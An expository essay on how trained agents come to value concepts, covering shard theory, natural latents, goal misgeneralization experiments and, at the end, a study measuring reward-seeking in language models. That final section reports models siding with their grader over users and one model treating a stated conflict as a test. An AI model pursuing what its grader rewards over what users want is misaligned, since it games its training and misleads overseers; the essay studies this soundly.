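Reflection also changes an agent's concepts. The agent acquires concepts of its own motives, its training and the machine it runs on, and starts to use them in its decisions. Soares argues that the resulting values are very sensitive to how the agent resolves its internal conflicts. Many people could drop a nuclear bomb on a hundred thousand others but could not kill them one by one. On reflection, they might conclude that they should care about distant people as much as those in front of them, or that they needn't care so much about either. An observer also cannot predict the outcome from the strength of each feeling. Someone may greatly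 enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet on reflection keep the unease and lose the enjoyment.

Turner replied that strength is still some evidence, since people are more likely to endorse what they enjoy often. To last, a shard must also be active across many situations, including while the agent is reflecting. He said a shard can disappear if it conflicts directly with other powerful shards, as when kindness opposes the enjoyment of mockery. A diamond shard and a shard for making staples would compete only for materials, which they could divide. If the diamond shard is strong when the agent settles its values, it would count against any settlement that led to no diamonds.

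Another commenter thought that a shard's closeness to planning would matter more than its strength in ordinary situations. On this view, the settlement mostly reflects the one or few shards most involved in the reflection, such as a drive to do science or to gain power. The agent would plan around the others without regarding them as deep values, as a person might with an urge to eat ice cream whenever they see it. This concern applies to the diamond story, because the agent in it also learns to seek power in most situations.

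A more hopeful commenter proposed treating reflection as one more situation to train in, and rewarding the agent when it reflects and concludes in favour of diamonds. It is unclear how active the diamond shard would be during reflection if the agent had learned it in mazes. The proposal also requires the agent's stated conclusions to be sincere. Turner concedes that shard theory has a substantial gap between the early reflexes and the later bargaining, and an agent would begin to reflect during this intermediate stage.

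People's desire for children provides some evidence for each side. One commenter doubted that people would give up having children just because evolution had also made them curious. Another answered that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, and that contraception lets people enjoy sex without having children. The first replied that many educated people still want children and have them, so reflection and new options don't always destroy an old value.

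Turner also lists an open question about an agent that has always thought of itself as a robot with a body and then discovers that it is running on many machines in a server farm. He asks whether its value for being "near" diamonds would still become active in the right way. He expects more thought to resolve this, but a commenter who liked the essay considered it one of the two hardest questions on the list. Nearly every reward in the story arrives when the agent gets near a diamond, and a value for being near diamonds depends on where the agent thinks it is, unlike a value for producing them, which would make sense whatever the agent turned out to be.

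## The view that some concepts carry over to any good model of the world

An agent could more easily keep valuing diamonds if every good predictor of the world ended up with roughly the same concept of diamond. Turner's story relies on something like this assumption, both when reward first strengthens the agent's concept and later, when the agent has outgrown its teachers. Wentworth stated the general idea in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*.

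Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* combines three claims. The first is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. For example, a gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, and the third is that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones. If he is right, an AI would have its own concepts of the things people care about, such as trees and other people, and engineers could specify those concepts precisely. He calls the hypothesis empirical and wrote in 2021 that nobody yet had the tools to test it. He hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the natural concepts in any environment.

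### Temperature in two pieces of gas

Wentworth later worked with David Lorell on the mathematics. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Both make exactly the same probabilistic predictions about these parts, but each explains them with a different latent variable, written Λ. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

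Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two pieces of a gas, some distance apart in a closed container that has settled to an even temperature. Once an observer knows the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one piece reveal nothing more about those in the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this property *mediation*:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

An observer can also work out the temperature from either piece alone. This is *redundancy*:

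Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent variable with both properties is a *natural latent*, so it contains everything the two pieces share and nothing else. The temperature rounded to the nearest ten degrees has redundancy but not mediation, because the two pieces still share the finer digits. The temperature together with the position of one molecule in the first piece has mediation but not redundancy, because that position can't be determined from the second piece.

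### Why Bob must have Alice's concept

Wentworth and Lorell first prove that a variable with mediation determines every variable with redundancy over the same parts. Suppose Bob knew the value of his mediating variable but still thought some redundant variable was equally likely to be 0 or 1. Given what he knows, the two parts are independent, so reading the redundant variable from X₁ and then from X₂ would be like tossing two separate coins, and the readings would disagree half the time. But redundancy means the readings always agree, so Bob's variable must already determine the redundant one.

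Wentworth and Lorell's main result assumes that Alice's latent and Bob's both have mediation. Alice can then be certain that hers is a function of his, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If hers is natural, it has redundancy, so Bob's mediating variable determines it. For the converse, they point out that Bob could use X₁ as his latent. X₁ counts as a mediating variable because, once Bob knows it, learning X₂ would add nothing to what he knows about X₁. He could also use X₂. To be certain in both cases, Alice needs a latent that is a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is redundancy.

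A commenter on *Natural Latents* noted that without the assumption about mediation, Alice's latent could be a constant, which Bob could always translate because it has no content.

The result offers a way to carry a goal from one model to another. If Alice assigns a utility to each value of a natural latent, and g is the function that recovers her latent from Bob's, then the goal in Bob's terms is

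U_B(Λ_B) = U_A(g(Λ_B))

This translation is exact, whereas de Blanc had to search for the best compromise between two corridors. It also helps with his temperature example. An agent that adopts quantum physics may have no classical atoms in its new model, but if it still makes the same predictions about the two pieces of gas, it must be possible to recover the temperature from whatever it uses to explain them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could test whether their concepts are natural latents to check which are likely to carry over to future theories.

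### Two batches of coin flips

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They illustrate it with a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be anything from "always tails" to "always heads". Someone flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips.

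The coin's bias satisfies the mediation condition exactly, because the two batches are independent once the bias is known. The first batch's median satisfies the redundancy condition approximately, because the second batch usually has the same median. After seeing the second batch, an observer still has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half.

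Under the approximate theorem, if mediation fails by at most ε_med bits and redundancy by at most ε_red, the mediating variable leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about the redundant one. Here that is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, so someone who knew the bias would be nearly certain which side had come up more often. A direct estimate of the uncertainty is lower, at about 0.04 bits.

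The bound gets worse as the number of observed parts grows, so grouping them helps. For 1,000 rolls of a biased die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend comparing the first 500 with the second 500 instead of treating each roll as a separate part.

### Diamonds, nearness and beauty

An earlier explanation, also called *Natural Latents*, applies the conditions to dogs. Two large random groups of dogs give roughly the same estimates of what dogs are generally like, and an observer who knows these general properties can learn little more about one group from the other. The same reasoning works well for diamonds, because two random collections would yield nearly the same hardness, density and crystal structure, as would the two halves of one large stone. An agent that can predict one collection from the other should have information from which these properties can be recovered.

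Two agents could share the natural latent for diamonds and still disagree about an edge case, such as whether a stone made of carbon-14 counts, because collections of ordinary diamonds do not settle that question.

"Near me" is less likely to carry over. Inspecting a diamond won't reveal how far away the agent is. Two camera views of the room might each show where the robot's body stands, so "near this robot" could carry over to another observer's model. But that body is "me" only from the agent's own perspective, and an agent that discovers it is running on many machines may find that nothing in the room determines which place counts as its location. Many everyday concepts also depend on an agent, such as "behind", which presupposes a viewer, and "contaminate", which presupposes someone's preferences.

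What counts as beautiful depends on who is judging. One reader of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* made a similar point by contrasting trees with justice. Human ideas of justice probably depend on complex social instincts produced by a particular evolutionary history, so a mind that studied the rest of the world would have little reason to arrive at them. The reader added that a concept can become natural if influential agents use it, and Wentworth agreed. If two large groups of people rate the same jewels in nearly the same way, an agent that predicts people well may form an accurate concept of what they find beautiful, even if it doesn't care about beauty.

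Another reader distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique" one. Science shows that short summaries are useful, but different languages, cultures and schools of research summarise the same things differently. Another commenter described traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a reference island and track its position against the stars as they sail. Some anthropologists thought the island was an emergency refuge, although it is sometimes entirely imaginary. The navigators found Western maps very hard to understand.

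Wentworth answers that people's needs influence which natural concepts they use. A prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island would have no use for "snow". But he thinks natural concepts are roughly discrete, so two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow won't have two slightly different ones. As evidence, he cites how easily people learn a new word from a few examples. One of Turner's commenters feared that a few mistaken rewards could gradually shift the agent's value from "diamond" to a neighbouring concept, which couldn't happen if Wentworth is right about "diamond". However, the discreteness of natural concepts is a conjecture that doesn't follow from the theorem.

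### Agents that make different predictions

Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. An agent changes its mind about physics because its new theory makes different predictions, so the agent before and after a discovery may not meet this condition.

Small differences in prediction can lead two agents to very different natural latents. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell imagine a communication channel with a million bits of input and a million bits of output. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, the other that the output is random, and each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion. The first agent's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, because it expects the input and output to share all of it, while the second agent's is empty, because it expects them to share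 nothing. Each latent meets the conditions for a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit.

The agents' predictions are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc used. Fifty yes-or-no predictions would supply that much evidence if one theory got them all right and the other gave each outcome a 50% chance. So a modest experiment could plausibly move an agent from one view to the other, and its natural latent would change by a million bits.

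Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix. They constructed other natural latents for the two agents. These still differ in content by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the channel. They later proved a general bound for latents of this kind, which weakens as the number of observed variables grows. When a commenter in 2025 suggested that a superintelligence's concepts should map onto human ones wherever it predicts only slightly better than people, Wentworth and Lorell replied that the theorems aren't always robust to approximate agreement.

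One commenter questioned whether the counterexample was a defect, since researchers with two theories about the brain should change their concepts drastically after reading a short paper that decisively favours one. Another thought that a realistic agent would keep both sets of concepts and divide its confidence between them, as people do with rival hypotheses. Such an agent could still describe its old goal in its old terms, though it would have to decide what to do as its confidence in those terms faded.

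For diamonds, the condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because the agents need to agree only about the chosen observations. The discovery of quarks changed what physicists predict about particle collisions, but hardly changed what they predict about how similar the two halves of a diamond are. The condition is harder to meet when a person loses their faith, because they may change their mind about the events that God was supposed to explain.

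### When there is no exact shared concept

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents do not always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that can be read with certainty from each part, and a little noise is enough to remove it. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin toss and a copy of it. With a perfect copy, the two share exactly one bit. If a fresh coin toss replaces the copy 1 per cent of the time, they still have 0.955 bits of information about each other, but two observers who each see one of them can no longer extract any information that is certain to match.

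Approximate natural latents have limits too. In *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), Alice and Bob watch the same room through cameras in opposite corners. The essay defines a concept's *remainder* for Alice as the part of it that she could learn from Bob's camera but not from her own. Writing I for the information that one thing carries about another, the two remainders follow a rule that holds for any concept Λ and any pair of views:

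remainder for Alice + remainder for Bob = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

The last term is the mediation error, which is the information the views still share once the concept is known. If the concept explains everything the views share, this term is zero, and the remainders equal the information the concept contains beyond what the views share.

The smallest possible remainder can be calculated for views that follow a bell-shaped joint distribution. If the concept explains everything the views share, each observer's remainder approaches half a bit as the views become nearly identical, and falls to zero only when they are exactly identical. A concept that leaves some of the agreement unexplained can have a smaller remainder, but for nearly identical views the best balance between these two errors is still about a fifth of a bit.

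The biased die shows why the half-bit persists. If Alice has seen a long run of rolls, another run of the same length would halve the variance of her estimate. Halving the variance gives her half a bit of information, however many rolls she started with.

Half a bit often matters little. After a million rolls, Alice and Bob would both know the die's bias very precisely, and the half-bit would concern decimal places that hardly anyone needs. Coarse concepts also carry over better than fine ones. In the coin example, either batch of flips nearly always reveals which side the coin favours, although neither reveals the exact bias. Valuing clear cases of diamond is like asking which side the coin favours. An agent that tried to maximise a finely graded measure of "diamondness" would depend more on the details where its concept and the human one differ.

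### A translated concept and a value left behind

A good translation relates the concepts of two models, but an agent's value depends on which internal variable influences its decisions. Even where such a translation exists, the agent's behaviour may still depend on the old variable after its concepts change.

In Wentworth and Lorell's argument, Bob may use the whole of X₁ as his latent. If X₁ is the complete state of one piece of gas, Bob's latent determines the temperature, but nothing in his model represents temperature separately. To attach a value to temperature in Bob's mind, someone would first have to build the concept by averaging over the molecules. A commenter on *Three Kinds of Ontological Foundations* (2025) similarly distinguished models that can be translated in principle from models that are easy to understand, as with tangled code that behaves exactly like a tidy program.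 Wentworth and Lorell still expect many minds to represent natural latents directly, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what the parts share, and a system with limited room for information has reason to use it. They present this as an intuition and have not proved it.

An agent may not keep valuing the same thing when its concepts change, even if the old concept translates simply into the new ones. Suppose an agent has a single feature for diamond, with a weight of 3, and approaches diamonds with probability 0.95. Further learning then replaces this feature with two more general ones, "made of carbon" and "has diamond's crystal lattice". The translation is exact, because an object is a diamond if both features are active. But if the agent's behaviour becomes attached to the new features separately, with a weight of 1.5 on each, it will approach more than diamonds.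 It still approaches diamonds with probability 0.95, but it also approaches graphite, which is carbon without the lattice, and silicon crystals, which have the lattice without the carbon, with probability 0.82 each. Penalties for approaching graphite and silicon would teach it to respond only to the combination, but if training has ended, the mistake will remain.

Wentworth distinguishes having a concept from valuing what it refers to. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, he writes that an AI meant to pursue human values must connect its own goals to the concepts humans use, and that keeping track of "quoted human concepts" isn't enough. The jewel-rating agent only keeps track of such concepts, since it can predict which stones people will call beautiful without wanting any of them. Wentworth's alignment plan, outlined in *The Plan*, makes the connection a separate step. Researchers would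 look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and then redirect the AI's search for plans towards it.

Shard theorists hope that reward will make this connection without anyone locating the concept. If "diamond" is a natural latent, then at the start of training the network is more likely to have a suitable concept for reward to strengthen. An agent that later wants to preserve its values would also have a correct translation to find, but it would still have to notice that its concepts had changed and attach its decisions to the right concept.

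### Choices that the gas leaves open

Some philosophers of physics accept mathematical results like these but doubt that the world generally contains the concepts they describe. Temperature is Wentworth's favourite example, but even describing molecules in terms of heat involves choices that the facts about the molecules don't determine. Ludwig Boltzmann defined entropy by counting the ways a gas's molecules could be arranged without changing its overall state. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a physicist must first divide them into cells, and the entropy depends on the size of the cells. Radiation also has a temperature, even though it consists of photons instead of molecules, so no single microscopic property corresponds to "temperature" everywhere.

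The objection also applies to theories that succeed one another. Paul Feyerabend argued that a term like "mass" changes its meaning when a new theory replaces the old one, even where both theories give the same numbers. Robert Batterman has pointed out that the transition between theories is often abrupt. Sunlight passing through a glass of water forms bright curves on the table. The theory of light rays predicts infinite brightness along these curves, while the theory of light waves predicts fine fringes. Neither theory alone makes the pattern easy to understand. If theories at different scales need different concepts, a mind that learned mostly at another scale might have little use for the concepts people find natural.

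Wentworth's closest reply is in *Three Kinds of Ontological Foundations*. If an observer's measurements of a gas are even slightly imprecise, chaotic motion soon makes them useless for predicting anything beyond a few summary quantities such as temperature and pressure. He regards this as a fact about the gas, one that makes those quantities useful to a huge range of agents. This answers the cell-size problem reasonably well, because changing the cell size shifts the entropy by an amount that doesn't depend on the gas's energy, which leaves the temperature unchanged. Temperature could also be a natural latent in a gas and in radiation separately, whatever each is made of.

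But the reply still leaves some choices to the observer. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂, and a different division may have a different natural latent or none. People and today's AI systems plausibly agree on such divisions because the systems learn from photographs people took and text people wrote, which may also explain much of the similarity researchers find between networks. The diamond agent also starts with human recordings and text. If it later learned mainly from its own instruments and simulations, at scales where people have no everyday concepts, it would have less reason to divide the world as people do.

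## What small trained agents turn out to respond to

Researchers can test which concept an agent learns to pursue by training it in a game where the intended target and a proxy always occur together, then separating the two. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching it gave a reward of 10, and there were no other rewards. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged enemies competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than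 what it was rewarded for.

In training, moving right and getting the coin earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour learning to get the coin over learning to move right. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent failed to get it much less often, and more variation reduced the failures further. This supports Turner's view that fairly simple changes to the training scenes can separate a target from its proxies.

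Random variation does not always work, though. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents in small grid worlds still learned the proxy when the trainers drew levels at random. They did better when the training method selected levels with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that follows a proxy has high regret on levels where pursuing the proxy does not achieve the target, so this method tends to find those levels.

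The CoinRun agents might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The training method also uses a critic, which estimates how much reward is coming. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So the agent had learned to move right, while its critic had learned to value the wall. In Byrnes's account of the brain, the critic's ratings help to decide what a person does, whereas this critic only guides training. Still, the result shows that a critic can also attach value to the wrong thing.

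In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the corner of the screen where the game displayed pictures of the keys it already held. Soares predicted something similar, arguing that steps that help an agent earn reward can become goals in themselves.

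### Cheese or corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained 15 networks to guide a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner square for the first network, somewhere in the top-right 2×2 block for the second, and so on up to 15×15. The larger the region, the more often a network found cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but networks still used location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

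Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the 5×5 network more closely in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project that Turner proposed and supervised. They ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside its usual region and the mouse had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them.

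The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to the top-right corner, when it was few steps from the fork in the path, and when it was close to the fork in a straight line. Together, these three distances predicted the mouse's choice correctly 82.4 per cent of the time. The effect of straight-line distance is interesting because the mouse can't walk through walls, so that distance shouldn't matter to it. The effect would fit a shard that becomes active when cheese appears nearby. But the evidence for it is fairly weak, because dropping straight-line distance from the prediction lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and in four of the 13 networks the researchers compared, it had no effect or the opposite one.

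In an online post about the work, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the researchers corrected their first summary. They had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and had dismissed mazes that fitted neither as exceptions. They came to think the network's goals were richer than those two.

These results bear on the argument between Pope and Wentworth about whether the concept that best fits the reward displaces all the others. In the 5×5 training mazes, cheese matched the reward better than the corner did, since a mouse that went to the corner and stopped would usually miss the cheese. The pull towards the corner still survived 200 million steps of training, which looks more like Pope's ensemble. But heading for the corner was also a useful way to start, and it rarely conflicted with the pull towards cheese, so training did little to weaken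 it.

### Editing where the cheese is

About halfway through, the network has 32,768 *activations*, which are numbers it computes from its input. They form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that tracked the cheese. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, they replaced the channels' values with values recorded in a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese in that maze was in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. So the channels influence behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the location of the cheese.

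The researchers then set a single activation in one of these channels to a high value, as if there were cheese at that spot. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. They measured how well this worked by the network's typical probability, at each step, of moving along the direct route to the chosen square. In 13×13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly, so the network probably had other ways of tracking it. The mouse was hardest to steer to squares far from the path to the top-right corner.

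Psychologists who move a rat's water change what the rat believes about the water. Here the experimenters changed the internal representation directly, and the behaviour changed to match. This is good evidence that the behaviour was attached to that representation. But the edit changes where the cheese seems to be, and is little evidence of how much the network values cheese. In another experiment, the researchers took the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese and subtracted it from the activations. The mouse then usually behaved as if there were no cheese in the maze. Adding an extra copy of the difference did not make the mouse seek cheese more, though one might expect it to if the difference encoded the strength of a desire.

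The network also sees the whole maze at every step and has no memory. It can never act on a belief about something out of sight, as the baby does when she turns round for juice she believes is behind her, so this test can't distinguish a concept of cheese from a response to seeing it.

### When the easier feature wins

Turner expects training to draw most on strongly active concepts. Research on *shortcut learning*, networks' tendency to rely on an easy cue instead of a more reliable one, tests a similar idea with labelled examples. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated data from two hidden features. The "core" feature indicated the correct label 90 per cent of the time. The "shortcut" was at most equally reliable, but the researchers amplified it to make it easier for a network to extract. They measured how much more each network relied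 on the shortcut than an ideal classifier would.

When the two features were equally reliable, the networks relied more on the one that was easier to extract. When that feature was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less reliable. For example, they were biased towards a shortcut that was correct 85 per cent of the time when it was 64 times as strong as the core feature, and the bias was larger in deeper networks. The test was repeated with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. A standard image-recognition network relied too much on the colour of the larger shape, even when the colour of the smaller one predicted the label better.

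These results support Turner's expectation, but they also show why it might not help him. A shape's size in a picture has nothing to do with what a trainer wants the network to learn, and glitter might well fill more of an agent's view than whatever distinguishes a diamond. Hermann and colleagues also found little bias in linear models, which add up weighted features as the two-feature agent does, but one layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias. Penalising a few fakes might therefore correct a deep network less easily than it corrects the two-feature agent.

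Ease and reliability can also affect each other. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut became more available to a network as its correlation with the true label rose. If reward training works the same way, penalising shiny fakes would make shininess both a worse guide to reward and less available to the agent. Checking what a network learns first may miss some shortcuts, however. In a dataset of bird photographs with more than one shortcut, the paper's measure could not detect one that the network learned late.

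### Which objects an agent goes for after training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used reward to train agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. They then tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects in new mazes, including some colours and shapes the agents had never seen, and recorded which object each agent reached first. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though they had never faced such choices in training. When the researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7 per cent of the pairs they had held back.

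Brown and Young found that shape generally mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite with an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Brown and Young attribute their result to the kind of network they used, but Langosco and colleagues used the same broad kind, so the details of the objects probably matter too. A trainer could not easily have predicted either result.

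Most of the agents then trained on a second object. They kept some of their attraction to the first object's features, even if the second object had none of them. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new one gained less than it would have otherwise. Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model in which training changes ten weights, *w*, instead of the network's 4.8 million:

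v = φ · Sw

change in w ∝ (1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ

φ lists the object's features, v is the object's value to the agent, and p = sigmoid(v) is the probability that the agent goes to the object when it is the only one. The table S records how strongly the network picks up each feature and which features it confuses. Learning stops when v reaches 1/τ. Without S and this ceiling, the learning rule would be the same as the two-feature agent's.

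Suppose the ceiling is 4, all weights start at zero and the network picks up every feature equally well. The table shows the value of each feature once training reaches the ceiling.

| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

When the agent moves on to black crosses, "cross" already contributes 2, so "black" and "cross" split the remaining 2 points. The agent then values a red cross at 5 and a black cross at 4. If it had to choose between them, it would choose the red cross about 73 per cent of the time, although its most recent rewards were all for black crosses.

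With one set of 57 fitted numbers, the model made good predictions for 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained on one object, it also predicted the choices of agents trained on two. But a version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so order had a real but fairly small effect. The model also treats an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. That suits a red cross but may not suit a concept like "diamond", which is more than a list of visible features.

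### Plans inside puzzle-solving agents

Other researchers have looked for concepts inside agents that need to plan. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from reward, without any built-in component for predicting the effects of its moves. They trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to read its activations at each square. The probes could predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Over the whole board, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

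The researchers then built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes. By default, it took the short one. They added the pattern for "never step here" along the short path and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long path in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they edited, compared with about 30 per cent when they added random patterns of similar size. Similar edits made it push a box along a longer route in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random patterns.

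Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that such plans can be read without probes in a similar network. Its plans are held in 59 channels that store planned movements, most of them for one direction each. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the network's solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the network's other 37 channels and 41.3 per cent for 37 random planning channels. The weights that link the planning channels encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a world model. Strengthening these weights by a factor of 1.4 enabled a network trained on 10×10 boards to solve a 40×40 level.

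The Sokoban agents built concepts of future moves from reward training alone, because those concepts helped them earn reward. This complicates the picture in which prediction builds an agent's concepts and reward then attaches behaviour to them. The experiments are weaker evidence about what the agents value. After Bush and colleagues' edits, the agent took a different route but still put every box on a target. Neither group tested whether its agent cared about boxes on targets or about something that always accompanies them.

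A study of the Game of Hidden Rules produced similar-looking evidence without an intervention. In the game, a player sorts shapes into four buckets and learns only whether each move is accepted. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on two rules, such as circles in bucket 0 or circles in bucket 1, without telling it which rule applied. The agent learned to try one rule and switch to the other after a rejection. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-describes the agent's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features matched chosen shapes and buckets, and one was active when the agent started a game by trying a circle in bucket 1.

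Tan and colleagues did not edit these features, so they haven't shown that the agent's choices depend on them. They also trained the autoencoder partly to reproduce the agent's choice of action, which makes it more likely to find features that match actions. As a group, the features selected for the bucket concepts were also imprecise, since the agent chose the matching bucket only about half the time when any of them was active.

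### Agents that start without concepts

Turner's diamond agent has a concept of diamonds before its first reward, whereas the CoinRun agents had to learn from reward both to recognise coins, enemies and gaps in the floor and how to respond to them. "Move right" was easy to learn because it doesn't require telling a coin from the scenery. If an agent already had the concept of a coin, a link from "coin" to "go there" might be just as easy to learn. The CoinRun failure is therefore weak evidence against Turner's story, and the mouse's attraction to cheese is weak evidence for it.

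A rich world model could also make things worse. It would already contain a concept of the coin for training to use, but also concepts of the end of a level, of winning, and perhaps of whatever the trainers reward. If these always occurred together, rewarding the agent would still not separate them, and the easiest one to extract might still gain too much influence.

Experiments on small agents could test this more directly. Before it received any reward, Tan and colleagues' agent learned to imitate successful moves, mainly so that it would produce legal ones. An experimenter could instead train a maze network to predict what happens in thousands of mazes, with cheese in every possible place, and only then reward it for reaching cheese in the top-right corner. If Turner is right, it should go for the cheese much more often than a network that started with random weights.

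## What reward training attaches to in language models

A language model starts reward training with the rich world model that the CoinRun agents lacked. By predicting text, it has learned about diamonds, coins and promises, and also about exams, graders and reinforcement learning. Researchers can therefore use it to test whether reward connects behaviour to concepts the model already has, and whether those are the concepts the trainers intended.

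The most direct test comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research. They measured how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers in training. They define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that earns high rewards without thinking about the grader isn't reward-seeking by this definition, a distinction they credit to Turner. Their method resembles experiments that move a rat's water, except that they change a belief about the grader instead of a belief about a place.

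### Opposite beliefs about the grader

The simplest way to change such a belief would be to state the new one in the prompt, but capable models become suspicious of such statements. In one trial, GPT-5.5 interpreted a stated conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and wrote the code that the users supposedly preferred. Another model sided with the users, reasoning that graders would reward it for doing so.

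The researchers used *synthetic document finetuning* instead. For each set of invented claims, they had a language model write about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers, and then trained the model under study to predict the text. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on it, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them. In shard theory's terms, the researchers tried to change the world model by prediction alone, without changing the links from concepts to behaviour. They acknowledge that they are assuming this worked.

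A model's response to one new belief isn't enough to show whether it seeks reward. Suppose a model learns that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python code, to ordinary loops. If it then writes more comprehensions, it may be seeking reward, or it may have concluded that users like them too. In an early experiment, researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership supported the law.

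They therefore set the grader against another party. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants a feature f and that, say, users want its opposite. Another copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce f:

gap = rate of f (grader wants f, users want not-f) − rate of f (grader wants not-f, users want f)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. To check the measure, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. But the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three other tests. The researchers think they trained it less thoroughly than the other two.

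They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken from early to late in a run of capabilities-focused reward training with no safety training. In fourteen coding tests, the late snapshot sided with the grader over users, leadership and a fictional European law more than the early one did. Preferences between two parties changed comparatively little when neither was the grader, so the later snapshots had not just become more responsive to any new belief. The increase in siding with the grader varied in size, and the evidence for it was mixed on some tests.

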